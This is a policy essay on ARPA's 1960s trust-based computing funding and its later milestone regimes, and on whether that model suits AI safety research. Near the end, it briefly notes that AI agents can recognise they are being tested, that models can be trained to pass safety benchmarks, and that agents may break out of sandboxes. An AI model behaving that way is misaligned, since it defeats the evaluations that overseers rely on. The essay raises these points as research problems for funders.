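# Whether trust-based ARPA-style program funding suits AI safety research today

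## Trust-based funding and how ARPA practiced it in the 1960s

In trust-based funding, the funder makes large research awards with few conditions and chooses people or groups on its judgment of them rather than on a detailed project plan. The classic American example is the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) in the 1960s, a computing office with a staff of two or three inside the US Defense Department's small Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972). Its director picked a few groups of researchers and gave them large sums for years at a time, without needing outside reviewers' scores. Those groups built early interactive computer systems, did much of the first research in artificial intelligence, and connected their machines through the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew.

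Governments and foundations that pay for AI safety research, meaning technical work on making AI systems behave as intended, understanding them, and measuring and limiting the harm they can do, now face the practical question of whether to fund research this way again. The field is young, its methods are unsettled, and few of its researchers have long records, so funders cannot rely on established experts for a settled answer and must decide whom to trust. ARPA's officials were in a similar position. According to *Creating the Needed Interface*, a Telepolis essay on the history of IPTO, computer science did not yet exist as a field when the office's first director took up his post.

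Public agencies more often choose projects by peer review, in which outside researchers in the field, often as a panel, read and score proposals. The agency then funds the chosen projects through grants or contracts. A grant supports work the researcher has proposed and largely leaves its direction to them. A contract buys work on agreed terms. It may set milestones, which are technical results due by a set date, and further payment can depend on meeting them. IPTO paid its groups by contract, but its directors often ran the contracts like generous grants.

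ARPA leaves much of the choice of what to fund to a program manager. Windham and Van Atta's *DARPA—The Innovation Icon* describes the job today. The manager proposes a research program, wins approval for it, writes the call for proposals, picks the groups, then supervises and helps them, usually during a term of three to five years. Managers have wide discretion, meaning that they must follow rules but decide on their own judgment, without a binding score. In the 1960s, the director of IPTO did most of this himself, with fewer rules.

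### One man's judgment

Neil McElroy, President Eisenhower's defense secretary, set up ARPA in February 1958, four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The agency has no laboratories of its own, so its results depend on the outside groups it pays. In 1961 the Defense Department gave it a research program on command and control, the systems through which commanders gather information and issue orders. In 1962 Jack Ruina, then ARPA's director, hired J.C.R. Licklider to run the program.

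Licklider was a psychologist who had taught at MIT and then led computing work at the consulting firm Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN). He believed that command and control was essentially a matter of how people and computers work together, and he turned the program into one on interactive computing. By early 1964 the office had a new name that reflected the change. Ruina and his successor, Robert Sproull, listened to him and then left him alone. In a passage that Telepolis reprints, Licklider wrote that once they had decided they supported the work, they "spent little time heckling me."

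The office's first awards show how much one expert's view could shape its funding. Licklider favored time-sharing, in which one large computer switches among many users so quickly that each can work with it directly. Kita (2003), in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, found no mention of time-sharing in the 1961 study that led to the office's creation, but eight of the first nine organizations the office funded in 1963 had projects related to it. A panel working from that study would probably have spent the money differently. The early time-sharing systems could not even support the graphic displays that command and control needed. Kita attributes Licklider's choice to a vision he had held since before he joined ARPA, of "thinking centers" where many people would share one machine's memory and programs, with a network joining the centers.

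### From a conversation to a contract

Licklider began by looking for the best people the subject might interest, he told Aspray and Norberg (1988) in *J. C. R. Licklider Interview*. Years earlier, when recruiting young psychologists, he had hired anyone who scored 85 or better on a test of analogies. He couldn't very well test professors, so he relied on personal acquaintance. He knew MIT, its Lincoln Laboratory and BBN from the inside, and he spent much of his time visiting laboratories. Strangers who brought ideas to the Pentagon usually met his screener, Colonel Cleven, whose job was to make them feel welcome but give them no money unless they had something worthwhile. Licklider guessed that one in thirty or forty did.

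Gilliam (2025), in *A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA*, quotes the historians Roland and Shiman on how IPTO officials usually arranged projects. An official would call a researcher and ask whether they would like to do a project for ARPA. If the two agreed, the researcher would submit a proposal that the official had in effect already approved.

Licklider's first big award went to Project MAC, the MIT program on time-sharing and interactive computing led by Robert Fano. Licklider later recalled asking Fano for a "statesmanly" proposal because a lot of people were going to read it. It had to include interactive computing, time-sharing, and the idea that computers serve communication as much as calculation. He also wanted assurance that good people would do the work, and a summer study that would bring in researchers from across the industry. As an unwritten condition, he expected a lot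 of help from MIT, such as researchers taking time off to visit other groups or to think about where the whole program was going.

Fano wrote well and needed only two or three long conversations with Licklider. For some other groups, Licklider practically wrote the proposal himself because he could not persuade the researchers that it had to have milestones. "Don't ask why you have to have milestones," he said of those exchanges, which suggests that he included them more for readers at the Pentagon than for the researchers.

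Lawrence Roberts, who ran the office from the late 1960s until 1973, described a somewhat stricter routine to Norberg (1989) in *An Interview with Lawrence G. Roberts*. He would visit MIT to hear what new work the researchers wanted to do, approve some parts and reject others, and then wait for the year's overall proposal, which might be rewritten twice. He then took the written plan to ARPA's director and explained it orally, nearly always in a meeting. Roberts said he needed no formal evaluation, only his own approval and the director's. An Army or Air Force office then handled the contract and checked the accounting, while ARPA's staff hurried the process along.

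Roberts still sought outside opinion informally, trying out most new ideas on the principal investigators, the lead researchers of the groups he already funded. For a speech-understanding program, he invited bids and had the investigators help review them. ARPA also held a competition for the contract to build the ARPANET, which BBN won. But Roberts treated the investigators' views as advice. He told Norberg that they would have voted against the ARPANET, largely because they did not want to give up time on their own computers. His account flatters him, since he overruled them, but if it is right, a binding vote of the field's leading people would have stopped or delayed the office's most famous project.

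Awards tended to continue once made. New contractors "were not that common," said Roberts, who called the process very introverted. He did let programs shrink or close, often after the leading people had left, as happened at the RAND Corporation. Outgoing directors also customarily chose their successors, according to Telepolis, until a new head of ARPA broke with the practice in the mid-1970s. Licklider considered choosing Ivan Sutherland as his successor perhaps the best thing he did. To guard against favoritism, Licklider avoided funding his old firm, BBN. When Leo Beranek, one of its founders, complained, Licklider told him to deal with the ARPA director's office instead.

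### The centers of excellence

The office's best-known university awards went to what it called centers of excellence. Gilliam describes these as a way to foster a few first-rate computing departments while the field was still forming. The office funded Project MAC at MIT and a time-sharing system at Berkeley. Licklider also backed the artificial intelligence research of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon at Carnegie, in Pittsburgh, and of John McCarthy at Stanford. McCarthy had earlier done much to promote time-sharing at MIT. Outside the universities, Licklider funded the System Development Corporation, a software contractor in California, and Douglas Engelbart's group at the Stanford Research Institute.

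Project MAC was called a project rather than a laboratory because it drew on laboratories that MIT already had. Licklider insisted that it include artificial intelligence, time-sharing, interactive graphics, and one researcher's models of protein molecules, which he expected to make a dramatic demonstration. MIT had a good deal of freedom over the rest.

Much of this work was already under way. Licklider had come for one year and stayed for two, which was too short a time to start anything large and see it finished, so he funded projects that others had begun. The Office of Naval Research had paid for the start of Fernando Corbató's time-sharing system at MIT, and ARPA's money greatly sped it up. Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that he could not point to anything he had done himself. He could often visit a working laboratory, and sometimes see a half-built machine, so his trust in these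 groups rested on more than a hunch about talent.

Roberts thought the most important product of the university awards was people. Large contracts let departments expand and attract students, and he believed many of the computer industry's later leaders came out of these projects.

### How much, and for how long

Roberts thought he could recruit managers of the caliber that industry would put in charge of large groups only by giving each one a large budget. He had looked at the Air Force, Army and Navy research offices, where, as he saw it, an officer might control $200,000 a year and award it in pieces of $10,000. That budget paid for about three full-time researchers, so he believed the job attracted nobody better than a manager of three people. He kept IPTO to two or three people, later about four, each handling something like $10 million to $20 million, and told them to keep the average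 contract at about $1 million.

Roberts sent most small proposals to the Air Force or placed them inside a large award such as Project MAC, though an exciting $50,000 project could still be funded on its own. He also thought large awards were easier to supervise, because one trip to a million-dollar laboratory took far less effort than reviewing ten separate $100,000 activities.

Licklider had committed money years in advance. When Roberts arrived at the end of 1966, Project MAC had funds for the next three years. Congress did not like this much, but advance funding let Roberts keep the older projects running on money already set aside and spend the new appropriation on new work.

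The office's total budget is harder to establish. In an interview about twenty years later, Roberts remembered about $16 million when he came, then $30 million, then $45 million, and about $50 million by the time he left. Norberg showed him congressional figures that started at $18 million for 1967 but reached only about $28 million in 1971. Roberts supposed that the list left out a category of money. Timing may also explain part of the gap, since for a year or two he was spending new appropriations on top of Licklider's reserves. The lower figures at least come from documents rather than memory. Roberts said the money for the universities' basic research stayed at roughly the $15 million that Licklider had established. The increase went to projects he could explain to Congress under a name, such as the network, speech understanding and the ILLIAC IV, a very fast computer that the University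 of Illinois was designing.

### Meetings of the funded groups

Licklider wanted his contractors to behave as a community. He often brought them together for discussions that ran late into the night, with a little alcohol. Before a meeting in April 1963 he sent them an eight-page memo addressed to the "Members and Affiliates of the Intergalactic Computer Network." The title was a joke, but Kita treats the memo as a modestly presented version of Licklider's research agenda. It includes pages on what a psychologist might one day do at a console connected to distant computers.

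His successors made the gatherings more regular. Norberg had seen agendas for meetings of the principal investigators from 1965 to about 1971, and Roberts recalled that each investigator presented his own work. The director learned at these meetings what everyone was doing and could announce what he wanted next. At the Michigan meeting in early 1967, Roberts laid out his plan for a network and told the groups they would be part of it. During a cab ride from that meeting, Wesley Clark, who had designed computers at Lincoln Laboratory, suggested a better design that put the network's software in small separate machines and left each group's main computer alone. Roberts wrote the idea into the request for bids.

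### Thirty to forty times a normal grant?

Popular accounts repeat a claim about how generously these groups were funded. Living Internet's *IPTO*, a web page on internet history, states that the office commissioned thirteen research groups, gave each a budget thirty to forty times as large as a normal research grant, and let it spend the money with complete discretion. The page cites no source. Its list of institutions is also unreliable, since it includes the University of South Carolina, almost certainly a mistake for Southern California, and omits Stanford University, where McCarthy worked.

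Living Internet's multiple of thirty to forty times a normal grant is possible. Thirteen groups sharing $15 million a year would have received about $1.15 million each, close to the average contract that Roberts aimed for. That matches the multiple if a normal grant was about $29,000 to $38,000. The same award would be over a hundred times the $10,000 pieces that Roberts saw the military offices hand out, and about 23 times the $50,000 projects that he thought of as small. IPTO's awards were certainly far bigger than the usual ones, but the exact ratio depends on what counts as a normal grant, which Living Internet never defines.

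Accounts from people who received the money give some support to the claim of "complete discretion." Leonard Kleinrock, who directed the installation of the first ARPANET node at UCLA, told Computerworld in *Happy birthday, Sputnik! (Thanks for the Internet)* that ARPA's program managers let investigators "run with research as they saw fit." In an interview quoted by Gilliam, Alexander McKenzie, who worked on the ARPANET at BBN, recalled that the firm did not have to file monthly spending reports or open its purchases to bidding. BBN chose a Honeywell computer for the network because it would do the job.

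However, the directors' own stories include a good deal of steering. Engelbart proposed building an interactive workstation around a local computer. Licklider funded him but asked him to connect a display to the System Development Corporation's machine in Santa Monica and work through its planned time-sharing system. Engelbart later called the first year very unproductive for his purposes. Roberts told MIT that he would no longer pay for work on compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, because he had no money for improvements of 10%. The researchers were upset, and he replied that the university could fund the work itself. He also told the groups that they would get no new computers until they had used up the capacity available over the network.

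So the groups had wide freedom over methods, staff and equipment within subjects the director chose, though he sometimes chose the equipment too. Researchers had little paperwork but got a great deal of personal attention. Licklider, who did not think of himself as much of a manager, left the Office of Naval Research and its Air Force counterpart to make sure progress reports got written, and if one was overdue, Cleven might drop in and coax it out of the group. Roberts went over every project with ARPA's director and sat in on meetings between the University of Illinois and Burroughs, the company building the ILLIAC IV.

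### Five features to test

A funder of AI safety research that copied this practice would adopt five features. One expert decides what to fund, taking the field's opinion as advice and needing to persuade only one superior. The money goes to few groups; ARPA funded nine organizations at the start and perhaps a dozen or so later. Awards are long, with funds committed up to three years ahead and renewal normally expected. Researchers have freedom in their work within subjects the funder has picked. Reporting is light because the funder keeps up with the groups by visiting and talking to them. ARPA did not keep all this up. Departments outside the centers complained that the office had overlooked them, and by the mid-1970s its officials were requiring milestones. In messages preserved in SAILDART (1975), an archive of the Stanford laboratory's files, they told McCarthy that his proposal cost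 too much and had too little to do with defense.

The features also depended on one another, as Roberts's reasoning about size shows. A staff of three could manage only large awards, and a fixed budget could fund only a few groups at that size. The director could visit them all, so he did not need much written reporting. A funder that copied only the light reporting and spread its money across several hundred small grants would have little idea what its researchers were doing.

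## What the ARPA record does and does not show

People who want to copy ARPA usually infer from its results that its methods work. *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs* (Cheney and Van Atta) observes that the agency's success has made others want to learn from it, and that the US government has tried several times to apply its model elsewhere. For IPTO, ARPA's computing office in the 1960s, the argument is that it trusted a few groups with large sums, those groups produced time-sharing and the ARPANET, and so this way of funding works.

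Time-sharing and the ARPANET are both imperfect evidence for trust-based funding. Work on time-sharing at MIT had begun with Navy money, so ARPA can take credit only for speeding it up. Roberts made a bold decision to build the ARPANET, overruling the researchers he funded, but he then put the work out to bid. Frank Heart, who led the project at BBN, recalled in an interview quoted by Gilliam that the firm had equipment on site and running nine months after it won the contract. Roberts was buying a defined system on a short schedule, unlike the open-ended awards to university centers. Roberts himself thought the main product of those awards was people, and it is hard to credit a person's later career to one funder.

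### What else the office had going for it

The field was very small. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of DARPA's 1980s AI program that starts with IPTO, describes a few people struggling to create a niche. Computers were so large and expensive that researchers had to work where the machines were. If a review panel had been asked in 1962 to name the best places for computer research, it would probably have listed several of the universities that Licklider chose. His judgment made a clearer difference to the research topic, since he chose time-sharing himself rather than taking it from the founding study. The early record is therefore better evidence for letting one expert choose a research direction than for relying on one expert to identify talented researchers.

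ARPA also paid for a good part of the field. By Roland and Shiman's figures, the federal government supplied about two-thirds of the country's spending on computer research in the 1950s and still half of it in 1965. IPTO was a main source of that money through most of the 1960s and 1970s. A funder that large will have supported many of a field's successes however it picks its grantees. IPTO's budget was also rising, so Roberts could start the network without taking money from the universities, and a poor choice did not force him to drop a good one. He could even afford the ILLIAC IV, which was the fastest machine in the world until it shut down in 1981, but was enormously expensive to build and debug, and very hard to program.

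Companies were interested in computers by then, but the government paid for longer-term research. As the industry grew, the federal share of spending fell to a quarter by 1975 and 15% by 1979. Apple released the Apple II in 1977, and competing personal computer companies eventually spent far more on research and development than the billion dollars DARPA put into its 1980s program. IPTO had its greatest influence before the industry began spending on that scale.

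The last advantage was having the military as a partner. Fuchs notes in *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* that some analysts see DARPA's single customer and clear mission as essential to its success. But Roberts and his predecessor, Robert Taylor, built the ARPANET without any demand from the armed services, which took an interest once it began to work. Still, the Defense Communications Agency then took over running the network, which freed IPTO's people and money for other work. A funder without such a partner has to maintain its successful projects itself or find someone else who will.

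All these conditions held at once, and there was only one IPTO, so its history cannot show how much of the success came from the method. It would help to know what other funders of computing got for their money. John Alic complained in *Computer technology* (2003), his review of Roland and Shiman's book for *Issues in Science and Technology*, that the book gives no sense of what DARPA or other agencies spent on similar work, perhaps the first thing policy readers would ask.

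### Missing failures and overlooked universities

Roland and Shiman suggest that DARPA may fail in 85% of its attempts. A high failure rate is no disgrace for an agency that looks for risky projects, and they write that IPTO's few successes made up for the rest. Testing that claim would require a list of everything the office funded, with costs and results. A handful of famous projects are not enough evidence, because people remember them for having worked.

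Roland and Shiman learned how hard such a list would be to compile. DARPA commissioned their book. The official who first hired them wanted a history based mainly on interviews with him and his colleagues, but they insisted on using documents too. A later official, Howard Frank, decided to cancel the contract because a favorable history would look like a whitewash and an unfavorable one would help the agency's enemies. He agreed to go on paying, then changed his mind again. Roland and Shiman did not think anyone was hiding much. Staff could not see why historians wanted the agency's files, and the two found the better documents in the garages, attics and basements of former employees.

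Much of the other evidence is testimony from people who gave or received the money. Allen Newell, whose AI research at Carnegie was among the first that Licklider backed, recalled that his group told ARPA in general terms what it planned, and once the money came, "we did what we thought was right with it." Heart and his BBN colleague Alexander McKenzie both praised the old ARPA in their interviews and criticized the rules that came later. They knew the work firsthand, but their firm had won the contract. Heart said that large government computer projects chosen in the usual way had often failed, but he declined to name any.

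Researchers at departments that felt overlooked saw it differently, because most of the money went to a few institutions, including MIT, Carnegie and Stanford. Illinois, Utah and Columbia also had awards as centers, but did not last long in that role. MIT's share was so large that people joked that the MAC in Project MAC stood for "More Assets for Cambridge." Roland and Shiman explain that a rich center attracted the best students and researchers, who attracted more money, so a department that might have become excellent never got the chance. The same few people also moved between awarding and receiving the money. Licklider apparently reviewed the Project MAC proposal alone, and he later went back to MIT to direct the project.

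Roland and Shiman found that even computer researchers outside the ARPA circle tended to think its agenda reasonable and its results worth the money. They came across no significant charges of cronyism. But nobody knows what the overlooked departments would have done with a share of the money, and the agency's network did miss things. In the late 1970s most computer professionals, including those around DARPA, were contemptuous of the personal computer. The agency also discounted neural networks, the technique on which today's leading AI systems depend, in its 1980s program. Outsiders might have missed both as well, since contempt for personal computers was common well beyond ARPA's circle. Still, spreading the money more widely would have improved the odds that somebody was working on them.

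### Congress and Heilmeier ask for results

Congress began to change the practice. Senator Mike Mansfield, who thought the Defense Department was out of control during the Vietnam War, attached a provision to the Defense Appropriation Act of 1970 that barred the department from basic research. Congress repealed the Mansfield Amendment the next year, but the department kept the policies it had adopted to comply. Roberts recalled that he had to produce much more paperwork and add development projects to the research so he could defend the mixture. When he described AI work to Congress, he stressed its possible impact more than its theory.

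When Licklider returned to run IPTO in 1974, he found that ARPA had changed. In a passage quoted by Telepolis, he wrote that Stephen Lukasik, then ARPA's director, did not accept something as a proposal unless it had milestones. Stanford submitted one that Licklider thought was full of good ideas, but it had to be completely restructured to include milestones. Les Earnest of Stanford's AI laboratory argued for the researchers that "there's no way to schedule discoveries."

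George Heilmeier, a physicist and engineer who became the agency's director in 1975, put six questions to every proposal. He asked what the limits of current practice were, what state the technology was in, what was new in the idea, how to measure success, what the milestones and "mid-term exams" would be, and how he would know that the researchers were making progress. He read the agency's orders himself and often sent them back. As he remembered it, a group of AI researchers came to tell him that his job was to get money to good people and ask no questions. He told them that was irresponsible, and later said they had wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon."

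At the start of the 1970s, about 60% of IPTO's money went to basic research and 40% to applied work. During Heilmeier's two years or so in charge, the proportions roughly reversed while the total stayed flat. Roland and Shiman write that, by all accounts, this forced some useful reforms on AI research, though the researchers hated it. Robert Kahn, who managed IPTO's networking projects, did well under the new rules. He and the computer scientist Vinton Cerf designed the protocols that let separate networks join into an internet, and the military adopted them as a standard in 1980. Kahn's projects were easy to justify because they visibly worked, and it may also have helped that he and Heilmeier had been graduate students together at Princeton.

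The best-known casualty was Speech Understanding Research, the program to get computers to understand spoken language for which Roberts had invited bids. Heilmeier cut its money drastically, and accounts of why contradict each other. Roland and Shiman write that the program had failed to achieve its benchmarks. According to Telepolis, he ended it even though it had met its milestones. Neither account gives the targets or the scores, so whether the program met its targets remains unsettled.

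Telepolis draws on witnesses who were not neutral. Licklider had great hopes for the program, and Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research supported IPTO's work. In Denicoff's account, Heilmeier doubted the whole field of AI and asked a committee of outside scientists, the Jasons, to examine it. After a bitter political fight, he settled for ending the speech program. If that is right, the milestones had little to do with the decision. Licklider later wished he had been more patient in explaining AI to Heilmeier, who wanted to understand it the way he understood liquid crystal displays. DARPA took up speech again in the 1980s, and by late 1989 a system called Sphinx could recognize a thousand-word vocabulary from any speaker with 94% accuracy, at close to the speed of speech. Heilmeier may have delayed a promising line of work, though he may also have been right that it was premature,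 since the later systems owed part of their success to much faster computers.

Heilmeier had as much personal power as Licklider to decide which projects to fund and which to end, but he expected researchers to give him reasons in advance.

### Strategic Computing and the 1984 Act

In 1983 DARPA began Strategic Computing, a ten-year program to build machine intelligence that cost just over $1 billion. Kahn, who by then directed IPTO, wanted to fund chips, computer designs and AI software together and pursue whatever worked. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, believed that Congress and the armed services would pay only for products. The plan therefore promised three products: a driverless vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and battle-planning software for the navy. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle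 Management*, Kahn thought naming applications so early was more or less futile, but Cooper's version won support.

Congress changed the rules for spending the money just as it began to arrive. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 required agencies to seek "full and open competition" through sealed bids or competing proposals, with exceptions for good cause. Charles's *'84 Law Angers Defense Contractors* explains that the Act was meant to end "sweetheart" deals between the Pentagon and its contractors. Congress had also told agencies in 1983 to advertise purchases above $10,000 and wait at least thirty days before negotiating. Even before the Act became law, Cooper ordered his staff to hold competitions wherever possible, because he thought a program that would soon hand out $100 million a year was too big for an old-boy network.

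For managers, the worst part was a limit on contact with potential contractors. They had always designed programs by talking to researchers about what was possible and who could do it, but such conversations now looked like collusion. Ronald Ohlander, who ran the AI projects, could bring researchers together to help write the general plan, but he could not discuss who would do what, because they were now competitors. Charles reported that buying research took almost twice as long as before. He identified the president of BDM International, a firm that itself held DARPA work, as the law's most prominent critic in the research industry.

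Managers disagreed about how much damage this did. Paul Losleben, who ran the chip program, said he accomplished less with twice his old budget because he had lost the freedom to work with the researchers and set a direction. Ohlander's budget grew from $14 million to $55 million in two years, and he complained mainly that he could not hire staff fast enough. McKenzie, speaking for the contractors, admitted that fraud was real and the balance hard to strike. He argued that the government should hold researchers accountable for results "rather than accountability for the pennies," but allowed that close checks on spending probably matter more when a project costs millions of dollars.

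To comply with the law, Stephen Squires, who managed the program's work on new computer designs, told DARPA's contracting agents what he was looking for and let them deal with the proposers. He could then still judge the formal submissions without suspicion of a private deal. His call for ideas was looser than a normal request for proposals (RFP), and Roland and Shiman call it "a cross between an RFP and a fishing expedition." It grew into the broad agency announcement, which came into use throughout DARPA. The announcement gave managers back some of their old freedom to look for ideas, but the search was now public and documented.

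Open competition changed the winners less than either side might have expected. Squires's first call drew 92 proposals, 58 from companies and 34 from universities. He found one promising newcomer among them, a start-up called Thinking Machines. His five other contracts that year went to projects DARPA already knew well. A call on expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning, drew 72 proposals, but none of them won the one contract awarded in that field in 1984.

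Competition did not protect DARPA from charges of favoritism either. In 1993 congressional auditors reported that the agency had played no part in any major purchase of new parallel computers from rivals of Thinking Machines and Intel. Squires lost his job that August, and Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy a year later.

### The driverless vehicle

The Autonomous Land Vehicle shows how milestones can affect research. Clinton Kelly, the DARPA official behind it, asked computer vision experts for a reasonable schedule, thought their answer far too cautious, and "sort of added twenty percent." After they protested, he settled on a compromise they still considered too hard. DARPA hired the aerospace company Martin Marietta to build the vehicle and separately paid universities and other firms to develop its vision software.

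DARPA then added an extra demonstration in May 1985, six months before the first one on the schedule. Martin Marietta's vehicle, an eight-wheeled box the size of a small truck, passed by following about a kilometer of road in just under 18 minutes, a slow walking pace. But the company had bought most of the parts off the shelf because it could not risk anything experimental. One of its road-following programs assumed that the ground was perfectly flat. Shadows, patches of new asphalt and the low autumn sun caused errors in the vision system. MIT, one of the groups hired to improve computer vision, did not get its contract until three months after the May demonstration, and three other contractors had to wait until 1986. Researchers were also supposed to test their ideas on the vehicle, but the engineers were too busy preparing the next demonstration to let them.

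By November 1987 the Autonomous Land Vehicle, which Martin Marietta was building for DARPA, could average 14 kilometers an hour and steer around plastic trash cans. The day after that demonstration, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon told a review panel that the program was "too much demo-driven" and that Martin Marietta spent its time shopping for existing techniques. Kanade had a conflict of interest, since Carnegie Mellon was building a competing vehicle, but DARPA still dropped the milestones. It canceled the program in April 1988, after a first phase that had cost over $13 million. The army had never asked for the vehicle and showed little interest in it, and one officer complained that it was huge, slow and painted white.

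Ohlander had backed Carnegie Mellon's vehicle, Navlab, so that researchers could run risky experiments without the press watching. It outlasted its rival by years, and a later version reached 62 miles per hour on a highway. This comes close to a test of trust against milestones on the same problem, and the trusted group did better. The comparison is imperfect because Carnegie Mellon had more experience with robots and much more time. The university had also promised to combine the other contractors' software in a shared system, but it decided its own software worked better, and little of the others' work reached a working vehicle.

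It is uncertain how much of the trouble came from the law and how much from the plan. Gilliam thinks a manager with the freedoms managers had in 1970 might have avoided some of it by settling expectations with the contractors early. But no contracting rule forced DARPA to set dates for abilities that nobody yet knew how to build. *ARPA and SCI*, another review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that many of the goals were premature.

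The rest of the program had mixed results. The pilot's assistant had the Air Force's support, but DARPA canceled it before it reached its goal, and its manager thought the push for an early prototype had made it less advanced than it could have been. The navy's planning software, which DARPA developed closely with the Pacific Fleet, went into use. So did software for planning military transport, which some say repaid all of Strategic Computing's spending on AI when it was used in the 1991 Gulf War. Nobody built the thinking machine that the plan had promised. Alic considers it misleading to call the whole effort a failure, since there are few measures for judging a program with so many aims. Roland and Shiman guess that Strategic Computing spent its money about as well as any government research program, and better than most.

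### Two methods under one name

DARPA has changed so often that Fuchs asks which version its imitators should copy. After more than 50 interviews, she concluded that program managers in its microelectronics office worked in much the same way before and after director Tony Tether began overhauling the agency in 2001. They kept in constant touch with researchers, brought together people who did not know one another, and vouched for new ideas to other funders. Funding shifted from star academics toward teams that included established companies. Most of her interviewees were insiders, but if she is right, much of what good program managers do can survive under either strict or loose rules.

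"ARPA-style" funding can mean large awards to people the funder trusts, or payments tied to dated results. Trust-based awards did well in the 1960s, but under conditions that made them look good, and nobody counted the failures. Milestones worked for Kahn's networks and the navy's software, where people knew roughly what to build and someone wanted to use it. They harmed the vehicle project, whose schedule called for results before the science could support them.

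## Checking whether AI safety research fits the method

A funder who wants to copy ARPA should first ask whether the method suits the field. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) tried to answer that question in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, working mainly from DARPA and from ARPA-E, an agency that Congress authorized in 2007 to do for energy what DARPA does for defense. All four had taken part in the National Academies' 2017 review of ARPA-E. They admit that nobody has managed to measure how well the ARPA model works, since a single success may justify many failures and may take decades to appear. Their conditions for a good fit are therefore informed judgments, which they did not test by comparing fields that meet the conditions with fields that don't.

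### Four practices that go together

Azoulay and colleagues break the ARPA model into four practices. The first is unusual freedom from government routine. The agency reports to the top of its department, has few layers of management, hires outside civil service rules and brings in program managers for short terms. The other three are that program managers design their own programs, choose projects at their discretion, and manage those projects closely.

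At ARPA-E, a manager on a three-year contract may spend up to 18 months consulting researchers and pitching a program to the agency's leaders, so most create only one. Programs often set hard targets. A 2010 program on storing electricity for the grid required applicants to project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, which the industry later adopted as a benchmark. ARPA-E collects outside reviews but does not choose projects strictly by score. About half of the projects it funded between 2009 and 2015 scored too low to have been chosen by ranking alone. Managers check progress every quarter. They expand budgets more often than they cut them, but a project that misses major milestones is far more likely to end early.

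The four authors suspect that these practices depend on one another. A manager who picks controversial projects can limit the damage by stopping the bad ones, so discretion may work less well without close management. They call this an open question. It matters here because IPTO in the 1960s relied on discretion and on picking the right people. Its groups had to report progress every quarter, but before Heilmeier took over in 1975, the agency did not emphasize milestones and reviews that could end a project.

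Azoulay and colleagues also sort funders by who supplies the ideas and who controls the work. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute leaves both largely to the scientists it funds. In an earlier study, Azoulay and two coauthors found that these scientists published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health for projects with set aims. The Gates Foundation picks a subject and lets researchers explore it, which is close to what Licklider did. Modern ARPA agencies pick the subject and also manage the work. Azoulay and colleagues' conditions describe fields that suit these modern agencies, so a field could fail one condition and still suit Licklider's looser version.

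### Does AI safety research meet the conditions?

The ARPA model needs a mission with goals and sub-goals that let a manager track progress. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that it would suit the NIH's BRAIN Initiative, which aims to revolutionize understanding of the human brain, because nobody can measure that understanding.

AI safety research partly meets this condition. Its purpose is clear enough, but its measurements are poor. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* warns that today's evaluations often fail when a model uses tools, works over long interactions or meets conditions unlike those in its training. Developers can also easily train a model to pass many of the tests. DARPA's *AI Forge*, a 2026 guide for university teams applying to a new research program, warns that current benchmarks for AI agents do not credibly predict real-world performance,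 partly because a capable agent can learn that it is in a test. Both funders want to pay for better tests, so they have some reason to stress how bad the present ones are, but a defense agency and a private foundation still arrived at the same complaint.

Milestones could work for some AI safety problems because researchers can measure the results, such as how often an attacker gets past a particular defense or whether an agent breaks out of a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can access. It is much harder to set a date by which a model's goals will match its developer's, and a score meant to track that might rise without any gain in safety. DARPA's driverless vehicle passed its 1985 demonstration partly with software that assumed flat ground, and a safety method could likewise pass a benchmark by relying on an assumption that may not hold outside the test.

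The ARPA model also needs an immature technology. Azoulay and colleagues picture progress as an S-shaped curve, slow while few people work on an idea, then fast, then slow again as the gains run out. The ARPA model suits the beginning of the curve, when a technology exists but few people have explored it. Most AI safety research meets this condition. Schmidt Sciences calls the science nascent and notes that fixes do not carry over reliably from one family of AI models to another. DARPA says that methods for interpretability, the study of why a model behaves as it does, do not yet work at scale.

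Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, is an exception. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, note that it began as a safety technique but also made AI systems more helpful. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), one author's analysis of a database they built, counts 25 papers on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. A funder has little reason to give it long-term funding. Basic research is at the other extreme. Schmidt Sciences says it supports such research, but Azoulay and colleagues think research done for understanding alone falls outside the ARPA model. Theoretical work on AI safety might do better with the freedom that the Howard Hughes Medical Institute gives its scientists.

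The last condition is that something keeps good ideas from being used. A new energy technology often needs a lot of capital before anyone can test it at full size, and it has to compete with established suppliers immediately. By contrast, drug companies routinely buy start-ups whose drugs have passed early trials, so promising drugs have a known path to market and an ARPA is less necessary.

AI safety research meets this condition, though unevenly. Companies will readily adopt a method that makes a chatbot more useful. To find work with weaker commercial appeal, Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about human feedback. Only two were about systems designed to be safe from the start, and one was about models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave to study the behavior.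 None dealt specifically with the dangers of AI systems interacting with each other. After considering reputation, regulation and usefulness to customers, Delaney and colleagues did not expect the companies to become much more interested in any of the last three subjects.

Their count is now two years old and leaves out unpublished research. That omission is also evidence of the blockage, because a company may withhold a safety result that would help competitors or show attackers what they have to defeat. Since then, outside funders have moved into one of the neglected areas, safety among many interacting agents. Schmidt Sciences has a research agenda on it, and DARPA has invited proposals on how a group of agents can keep working after an enemy takes over some of them.

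Azoulay and colleagues see seven difficulties for an ARPA-style agency, even in a suitable field. Its results may take decades to show, while its projects last about three years. It applies the same rules to universities, start-ups and large firms. The quality of its work depends heavily on the few people with discretion, who answer to few others and leave before anyone can judge what they funded. Their rapid turnover also makes it hard to maintain a culture of risk-taking. Researchers will stop sharing unpublished ideas if managers are careless with those ideas. Finally, someone has to take a working technology out of the laboratory.

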